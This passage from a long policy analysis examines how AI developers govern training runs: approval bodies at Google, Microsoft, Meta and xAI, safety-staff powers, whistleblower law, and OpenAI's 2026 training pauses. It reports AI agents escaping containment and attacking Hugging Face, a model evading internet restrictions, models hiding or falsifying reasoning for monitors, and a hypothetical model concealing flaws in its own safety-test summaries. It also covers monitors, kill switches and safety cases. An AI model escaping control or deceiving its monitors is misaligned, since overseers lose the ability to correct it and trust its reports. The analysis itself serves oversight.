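- The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on AI. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility.
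- The AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, one of the lab's founders, led it.
- The Launch Review forum approves the release of models.
- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It gives the board and management recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

Google describes only one of the four, the Launch Review forum, as approving models, and that approval is for release. Alphabet's directors can hear about the dangers through the Futures Council, but its recommendations can't stop a training run. The directors could order Google to stop one, as any board could, if they knew about it in time.

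Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff analyse the risk and plan a response when a model reaches an "alert threshold", set slightly below a dangerous level of ability. They involve outside experts if needed. "The appropriate governance function" then decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April, was still the latest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*).

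Google doesn't identify this function anywhere in the framework. The three-sentence section on governance names none of the councils. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin". The Launch Review forum presumably decides on releases, but outsiders can only guess who would decide whether a model may do risky work inside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, tells the public that its chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

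### Permission to help build the next model

Google's framework covers the decision to use a model to automate AI research, which other companies tend to miss. It lists this use as an example of "high-risk internal deployment". Once a model has reached one of Google's thresholds for AI research, the governance function must accept the remaining risk before staff can use the model this way. If Google had built Birch, and Birch had reached a threshold, the governance function would have had to decide whether Birch should help build Cedar.

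Google's lower threshold for AI research requires a model to have already sped up progress, so Google can't determine that a model has crossed it until the model has been doing the research. The higher threshold, full automation of a research team's work, avoids this problem, but a model could do much of the work on its successor before reaching it.

The April version partly fixes this with an earlier warning level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level if it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control without more safeguards. Google can test for this before the model starts work. A model at this level also needs approval for high-risk internal use.

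Google commits to a full assessment of a new frontier model only before its first release outside the company. It tests models at other times "as appropriate". Google could therefore use a model for internal research for months before anyone had fully checked whether it needed approval.

The rules for training are weaker still. When a model crosses a research threshold, Google requires safeguards against misbehaviour for releases and high-risk internal use, but not for "further development". Only the security measures apply to continued training as well. If Birch kept trying to leave its sealed environment halfway through reinforcement learning, this part of the framework wouldn't require Google to stop.

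Google can also judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers use for similar models. Its framework has no equivalent to OpenAI's requirement to tell the public if it lowers its required safeguards because of a careless rival, or to Anthropic's requirement that its trustees approve any case for continuing that relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

Google has shown that it will hold back a product. On 30 September 2026, it limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision probably cost Google some revenue, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one if the framework's conditions allow.

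### Less distance between the lab and Google

Google DeepMind has become less separate from its parent, Alphabet. In August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, writes that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive, and he reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Three of the lab's engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

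Kavukcuoglu is now responsible both for delivering Gemini and for the lab whose pace of research determines whether a model has crossed the lower threshold. The lab gave two accounts of its own progress in the autumn, and under the framework Google decides which one to act on.

Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of the lab and into its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

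Moving reviewers out of a lab has some merit because the lab's head can no longer cut their budget or block their promotions. But a lobbying department is a strange place for them, because its job is to protect Google's standing with governments, and an alarming finding about a new model makes that harder. The team could have less access to the models and a new reason to play down what it finds.

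### Microsoft's promise to pause

Microsoft starts checking earlier. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff run benchmark tests during and after pretraining, after later training, and before deployment. If a model shows frontier abilities, staff assess it more thoroughly and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Experts who don't work on the model's development decide whether to involve outside evaluators.

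At Microsoft, the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

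That promise clearly covers training, unlike most of Google's safeguards. But Microsoft names a decision-maker only for deployment, so it isn't clear who would order a pause in training. The framework also doesn't distinguish internal use from release. Most of the safeguards it lists, such as refusing harmful requests, giving customers guidance and releasing a model in phases, would do little about a model that works on its own successor.

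Microsoft may soon have to decide how its framework applies to AI research. A model reaches the "high" level for autonomy if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days, correcting its own errors. By November 2026, the best public models could complete some tasks of that length. The "critical" level requires full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft has set no levels for loss of control and is still studying how to test for it and how much risk to accept.

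Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes stronger reviews before release. In September the company's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited comments for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the code forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

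These rules could help an approver if training reliably instils them. The approver would have better evidence from reading the model's reasoning, and could rely on the model to comply with a shutdown order. But that compliance adds no safety if the executive in charge never orders a shutdown, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the code leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

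### Meta and xAI

METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). In its policy, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" risk threshold and the company couldn't reduce the danger.

However, Meta's thresholds covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, not AI research or loss of control, so a model could have taken over all the work on its successor without triggering the promise. Meta also defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not reach the threshold.

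xAI, which makes the Grok models, did include loss of control in its policy, along with malicious use. It relied more than most companies on numerical test scores, which leave less room for interpretation. But it described its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". METR listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. It also didn't list xAI among the nine that said when or how often they would test their models. On that evidence, xAI's policy gave nobody a duty to stop a training run.

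Meta and xAI each leave the final say largely to one person. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both men hold shares with extra votes, and Lichtenberg compared Anthropic's share structure with theirs. A director who wanted to stop a training run would have to overrule Zuckerberg or Musk, whose votes help decide who sits on the board.

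Musk's roles also give him conflicting interests. He has publicly backed a slowdown and sued OpenAI, but he leads a competitor whose share price partly depends on how quickly Grok improves. His roles could let him stop a dangerous training run without persuading a committee, but if he wanted to continue, it is hard to see who inside the company could refuse.

### A Chinese developer that signed the same pledge

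In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies for their most capable models. One of them was Zhipu AI, a leading developer in Beijing. By December 2025, METR had found twelve such policies, but none from Zhipu or any other Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Zhipu may review its models internally, even though METR's list includes no policy from the company. But without a published procedure, outsiders can't tell who would make the decision or whether a review would cover training. American companies that justify their own risks by pointing to Chinese competitors also can't know how careful those competitors are.

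### Four approvers inside larger companies

The table treats Zuckerberg and Musk as the approvers at Meta and xAI because they can overrule anyone below them.

| Test | Google's Launch Review forum | Microsoft's Executive Officers | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Google | Microsoft | Meta's board | SpaceX's board |
| Who pays it? | Google | Microsoft | Meta, mainly through his shares | SpaceX, mainly through his shares |
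| What does it see? | Evidence for a release; otherwise unclear | Test results and a staff recommendation | Anything in the company | Anything in the company |
| Can it stop the work? | Releases, yes; training and internal use, unclear | Deployment, yes; training, unclear | Yes, at any stage | Yes, at any stage |
| Who can remove it? | Google's management | Microsoft's chief executive and board | The board, but he has extra votes in electing it | The board, but he has extra votes in electing it |

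None of the four is independent of the company that wants the model. The two with the clearest power to stop training also have the most money at stake.

### Does a larger parent have more reason to be careful?

A large company with many businesses has more to lose from a disaster and depends less on any one model. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion would accept a risk of up to 1% to avoid a $10 billion delay. If Birch's makers belonged to a parent worth $4 trillion, the limit would fall to 0.25%. The parent could also pay damages for larger accidents, so the threat of lawsuits would give it a reason to prevent those accidents, unless it could confine the liability to a subsidiary.

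A diversified company can also survive a delay more easily. Nolan reports that in August Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its planned June launch. Google still had its search and advertising income. Microsoft can sell other developers' models while its own is delayed.

But a parent that builds the model into all its products may also lose more by waiting. If a delay to Birch also held back the parent's search engine and cloud services and cost $40 billion, the limit would return to 1%. Executives may also have personal reasons to avoid delays. Google restructured its lab after the missed launch and a series of departures, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Those delays were not known to be for safety, but an executive considering a safety delay might expect similar treatment.

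The more serious objection is that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies, whose directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. They don't have to balance those interests against a public purpose, as Anthropic's directors do, or ignore profits on safety questions, as OpenAI's must.

In practice, courts give directors a lot of freedom to decide what is good for shareholders in the long run. A board could defend a six-week pause as protection against lawsuits, new regulation or a loss of public trust. It would have more trouble defending a pause that helped the public but left shareholders worse off. In the example with the $4 trillion parent, this would be true of pausing any run with a risk between 0.01% (society's limit) and 0.25% (the company's limit).

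Shareholders can't always enforce their interests, though. Zuckerberg, Musk and the founders of Alphabet and Anthropic hold shares with extra votes. Microsoft has no such shares, so its leaders are the most exposed to investors who want faster growth.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Discovery Loop's aims include automating machine learning research, and Alphabet is a founding investor.

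## Can a company's own safety staff say no?

Most safety staff have to object from inside a company that someone else runs, unlike Jeff Dean, who was senior enough to leave Google and start his own. They can advise against a training run, delay it by asking for more tests, or stop it. But executives can ignore the advice or refuse to wait for the tests.

| Staff | Advise? | Delay? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
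| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | By asking for more evidence, though leadership can decide without it | No |
| OpenAI's teams that handle security alerts | Yes | Yes | A flagged job, if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | By withholding approval | Unclear if the chief executive disagrees |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Yes | Unclear | No published power |
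| Microsoft's expert reviewers | Yes | By calling in outside evaluators | No |

In practice, safety staff mostly advise and sometimes delay. Those at OpenAI have the clearest power to stop work, but it covers one job at a time, not the decision to train a model. It also depends on staff recognising the danger. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders advised against stopping the security evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

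On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who object to decisions about AI. The objection would have to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome. An outside supervisor would know who had objected, but the public would not.

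Copying the cord exactly could cause long delays. Suppose 500 employees could each stop a training run, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake. The company would face ten mistaken stops a year on average. It would lose ten days if each stop lasted a day, but more than a year if each lasted six weeks, and training would never finish. A company could sensibly let many people order a short stop but let only a smaller group extend it.

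### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Both leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work.

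Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

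Part of the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that had grown fourfold each year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 5% of the total a year later and just over 1% after two years.

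Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the board fired Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the firing, and without him the team had nobody influential enough to win arguments over chips.

Altman and Greg Brockman responded that they wanted to rigorously test models under development, which Kahn took as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling future models. That is a legitimate disagreement about research. Superalignment had no known role in approving models, so closing it didn't remove a veto. But the executives it might have objected to controlled its chips, and a safety team that can't run its experiments has less evidence to support an objection.

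Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. People change jobs for many reasons, so the number of departures doesn't measure how many disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo was one who did disagree, and he said he quit because he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

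On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining rather than safety. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such capable AI.

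*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to criticise Anthropic and spare OpenAI, but he criticised both. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that it would later, for example by skipping steps in overseeing its models. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but not that Anthropic had broken its rules.

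The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to do so.

Anthropic deserves some credit for having a senior researcher who felt able to write this while working there. But his statement didn't oblige anyone to stop a training run. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. He gave other reasons for it, so it is hard to know whether the resignation influenced him.

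Resigning can also weaken the next objection. If four people on a ten-person safety team oppose a run and three of them quit, the share who oppose it falls from 40% to about 14%. Those who stay keep their access and may persuade someone later, but they also help build the models they are worried about.

### The November report

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November). They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

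Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of AI companies felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would put profits first.

These accounts are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most employees at two large companies think. Worried people also have more reason to call a reporter. But the accounts fit what Hubinger had written under his own name and what OpenAI had disclosed about its agents, and neither company denied them in its quoted reply.

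OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay came before training, but the spokesperson didn't say how long it lasted or whether safety staff had asked for it.

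The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the models could still help train their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Why staff hesitate to refuse

Money can discourage staff from speaking out even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back a former employee's vested shares for criticising the company, or even for acknowledging that the clause existed. OpenAI also told employees they would lose their shares if they refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed".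 He added that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. But employees who feared losing their shares could still have kept quiet.

Employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, which gives the company more power over them. Anthropic's listing should reduce this power over its staff, but OpenAI had not yet gone public.

Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people who have the right to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US government study from March 2026, which found that sweeping agreements deter reports even when the agreements wouldn't hold up in court, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

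Career fears are harder to measure. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who can't tell either may decide it is safer not to object.

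Loyalty can have the same effect without any threat. Employees who believe their company is the most careful may think that stopping a training run would only help a worse company. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Employees with power over their company also don't necessarily make it more cautious. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of the chief executive.

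Safety staff also increasingly depend on the systems they are supposed to judge. Suppose Birch summarises 1,000 records of its own safety tests and hides a serious problem in ten of the summaries. If a reviewer compares 20 random summaries with the full records, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 18%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check about 260, but a reviewer under pressure to approve the run by Friday will probably check closer to 20. A different model could help with the checking, but it might miss the same problems.

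Staff have some power because experienced researchers are hard to replace and can embarrass a company that depends on public trust. OpenAI, for example, backed down over its exit terms after press coverage. But a threat to resign works best when many people make it together, which is difficult if confidentiality rules stop them from comparing what they know.

### Auditors who answer to the board

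Internal audit gives the board another way to learn what is happening inside the company. Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board, not only to the managers they are checking. Internal audit has been standard at listed companies and banks for years. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how it could work at AI developers.

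A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could then examine three things:

- **The model.** They would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model really does, and whether its safeguards block harmful outputs.
- **The systems around it.** They would check who can reach unreleased models, whether monitors catch suspicious behaviour, and how staff respond to incidents.
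- **The decisions.** They would check who can approve a model or overrule a safety recommendation, and whether warnings reach the board.

Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Major AI models were being released about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote, so an annual audit would miss about two in three. Decision procedures change more slowly and are cheaper to audit. At OpenAI, auditors of these procedures could find out how often leadership had overruled the Safety Advisory Group, and why the job on 20 September ran past the company's new time limit.

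In-house auditors know the company, but it employs them and may pay them in shares. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and the firm may want to keep the contract, like the ordinary auditors in Gujarat. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. This makes sense if only the board can dismiss the chief audit executive and set the budget.

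Internal auditors advise and don't normally stop anything. Their value depends on whether the board will act, which is doubtful where founders control the votes. But in 2023, internal auditors could have helped OpenAI's directors check what the chief executive told them.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees another way to report dangers. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The employee can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix it.

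Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who reported every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This rule would help in a dispute like the one over the January firing, if the law covered the employee and what she had reported.

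LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the protections. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who warns the public, and it doesn't cover outside evaluators or most contractors. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts included contractors and board members, and a California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed the contractors.

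Suppose an engineer at Birch's maker thinks the monitors are missing escape attempts during training. She can tell the attorney general if her job is to manage such risks and she has good reason to think the danger is catastrophic. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law. If the company punishes her for reporting, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about five seconds. She could also sue for damages, which would worry the company more than the fine.

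Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow the framework it published under the law. But critics say the framework OpenAI filed leaves out the company's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level. If they are right, an employee who saw OpenAI break that promise might have no violation to report.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes confidential reporting channels, a duty to tell employees about their rights, and a ban on retaliation.

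The strongest proposal is a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would be protected for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, without having to prove that the company had broken a law or meet a threshold of 50 victims.

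Sayidali and colleagues still want three changes to the bill. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it wouldn't punish a company for imposing one, whereas US financial rules do. It wouldn't protect unpaid outside testers, who can lose their access if they find something embarrassing. And it doesn't clearly forbid a company to take back a whistleblower's shares in retaliation, which one added sentence could fix.

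## Have developers stopped their own training?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed the company's top executives to warn that its security was inadequate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives ignored the warning and said testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

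After the attack, OpenAI twice paused some of its training. As far as outsiders know, no regulator ordered it to, so these pauses are the best evidence so far on whether an AI company will restrain itself.

### From the first signs to the attack

The models escaped isolation and got into Hugging Face's systems during hacking tests for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

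OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop. It took from May to July to recognise what the agents' unauthorised internet traffic meant. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating the server crash of 4 July as a security incident on 5 July, but resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Two weeks in August

OpenAI first responded to the attack by urgently pausing every run in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

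On 7 August, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense, so the public probably learned its length only after it had ended. Fortune (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI has paused any part of AI development over safety.

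OpenAI continued a lot of its work. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements, and the company kept running smaller training jobs to study how its models behaved. It didn't mention pausing pretraining. Many other Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first.

OpenAI didn't say who ordered the pause. Its announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee. Under the company's published procedure, Altman or someone he designated would make that decision. The same people, or staff working under them, presumably judged when each job could restart. OpenAI described the security standard a job had to meet, but it didn't publish the results for individual jobs or give anyone outside the company a vote on restarting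 them.

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that one reason for the slowdown was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, thinks this may have been the main reason.

OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires a halt. The written rule seems to have influenced the company even though following it was expensive, which is some evidence that such rules are not only for show. Still, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility that the model was "Critical".

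### Eleven days in September

The second pause began on 20 September, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already written a safety case for this kind of training, which relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitors detecting it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false, but the monitors quickly noticed the contact.

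Stopping the training job took much longer, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. A safety case that covers containment and detection but not the off switch is incomplete, because detecting an escape does little good if nobody can stop it.

According to the company's account quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider pause may have started later than 20 September. It did not cover less capable models. It may not have covered pretraining either, because OpenAI's wording could mean only training in which models use tools.

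Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. It added blocks in two independent layers and used its own strongest models as the attackers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes what these agents found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. That OpenAI searched this hard and published the results suggests it wasn't only trying to look careful. But it chose the attackers, decided how much testing was enough and declared that its system had passed. Again, it didn't name the person who made the decision.

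The two layers should help. If each fails once in 100 runs, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 runs. Joint failures may be more common with a model that actively looks for weaknesses, because it can keep trying until it has found one in each layer.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In late November it described pausing the training and evaluation of its best models as a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI gave no amount for either.

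The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. METR measured task length doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival would have gained about 17% in task length during the pauses, if OpenAI had made no progress. That would matter in a close race, but one good model could make up for it. The actual loss was probably smaller because so much work continued.

The monitoring may slow work more than the pauses did. An overhead of about 20% takes up about one-sixth of a fixed amount of computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, while the pauses took up about 7% of a year. A company that accepts this ongoing overhead may be showing more restraint than one that stops for two weeks, though monitoring also lets it continue training that it might otherwise have to stop.

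### Who writes a safety case, and who can reject it?

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries, where it concerns the decision to put a system into use. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases to training as well.

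卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes what a safety case should cover before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues:

- **Alignment.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model score well by cheating. They also look for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep trying to break them. The company stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
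- **Monitoring.** If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

Another employee then writes a dissent report, pointing out flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.

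OpenAI also has rules for moving a model from one stage to the next and for publishing incidents. The table shows who does what in each procedure.

| Procedure | Who writes or proposes? | Who challenges? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case for a training run | The training team | Another employee, in a dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Safety review before wider use of a model | Unclear | The Safety Advisory Group, in some cases | Under the published framework, the chief executive or a delegate |
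| Public disclosure of an incident | Any employee can propose it | Colleagues who disagree | The Safety Advisory Group, if staff can't agree |

The guidelines improve on OpenAI's older procedure. They apply to training, which the Preparedness Framework largely leaves out. They require someone to argue against the run before leaders decide, which should make it harder to accept a reassuring test result without checking it. The senior leader in charge of a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews, so at least one person can be questioned afterwards.

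However, everyone who writes, challenges or accepts the safety case works for OpenAI, and two of the three people with a veto lead its research. It's unclear whether Altman could overrule a veto. The board's committee and auditors should have access to the safety case, but their approval isn't required. OpenAI was still introducing these practices in late September, and nobody has published an example of a leader using the veto.

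The dissent report also depends on employees who feel safe disagreeing. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's norms, and that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They respond to claims about their contacts with outsiders and, in Wang's case, access to an executive's email. Wang says the access was left over from recruiting work, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

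The letter gives one side's account and doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for dissent. But an employee asked to write the next dissent report may not know which side to believe and so may write a milder one. Korbak and colleagues also warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are right, a safety case that was sound for one model could be too weak for its successor, even if the company follows the same steps.

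### The staged review of November

In the research stage of the review OpenAI described in November, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before staff can use a model, one test replays records of past coding work to see what the model would do. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

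The company also built a central "Control Room" for research jobs. Once someone orders a stop, it cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research also lose their output. This addresses September's slow shutdown, though someone still has to give the order. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if the model reaches the internet, which is the most obvious danger.

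The review leaves a gap for successor training because researchers can use a model inside the isolated environment before it passes the first review. OpenAI mentions an experiment in which 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematics problem, as an example of how large such research can be. Agents in the same environment could presumably help design the next model, so Birch could help build Cedar before anyone had reviewed Birch for ordinary office use. The safety case for Birch's training might cover this, but only if the team thought to include it.

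OpenAI has also had to decide when to give its staff access to a model again after it misbehaved. In one case, a model built for long tasks took actions its users hadn't wanted. OpenAI added a monitor that could pause the model's work and alert the user, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor. This was a sensible test of whether the monitor would catch problems OpenAI had already seen, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch new ones.

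### Have other developers paused?

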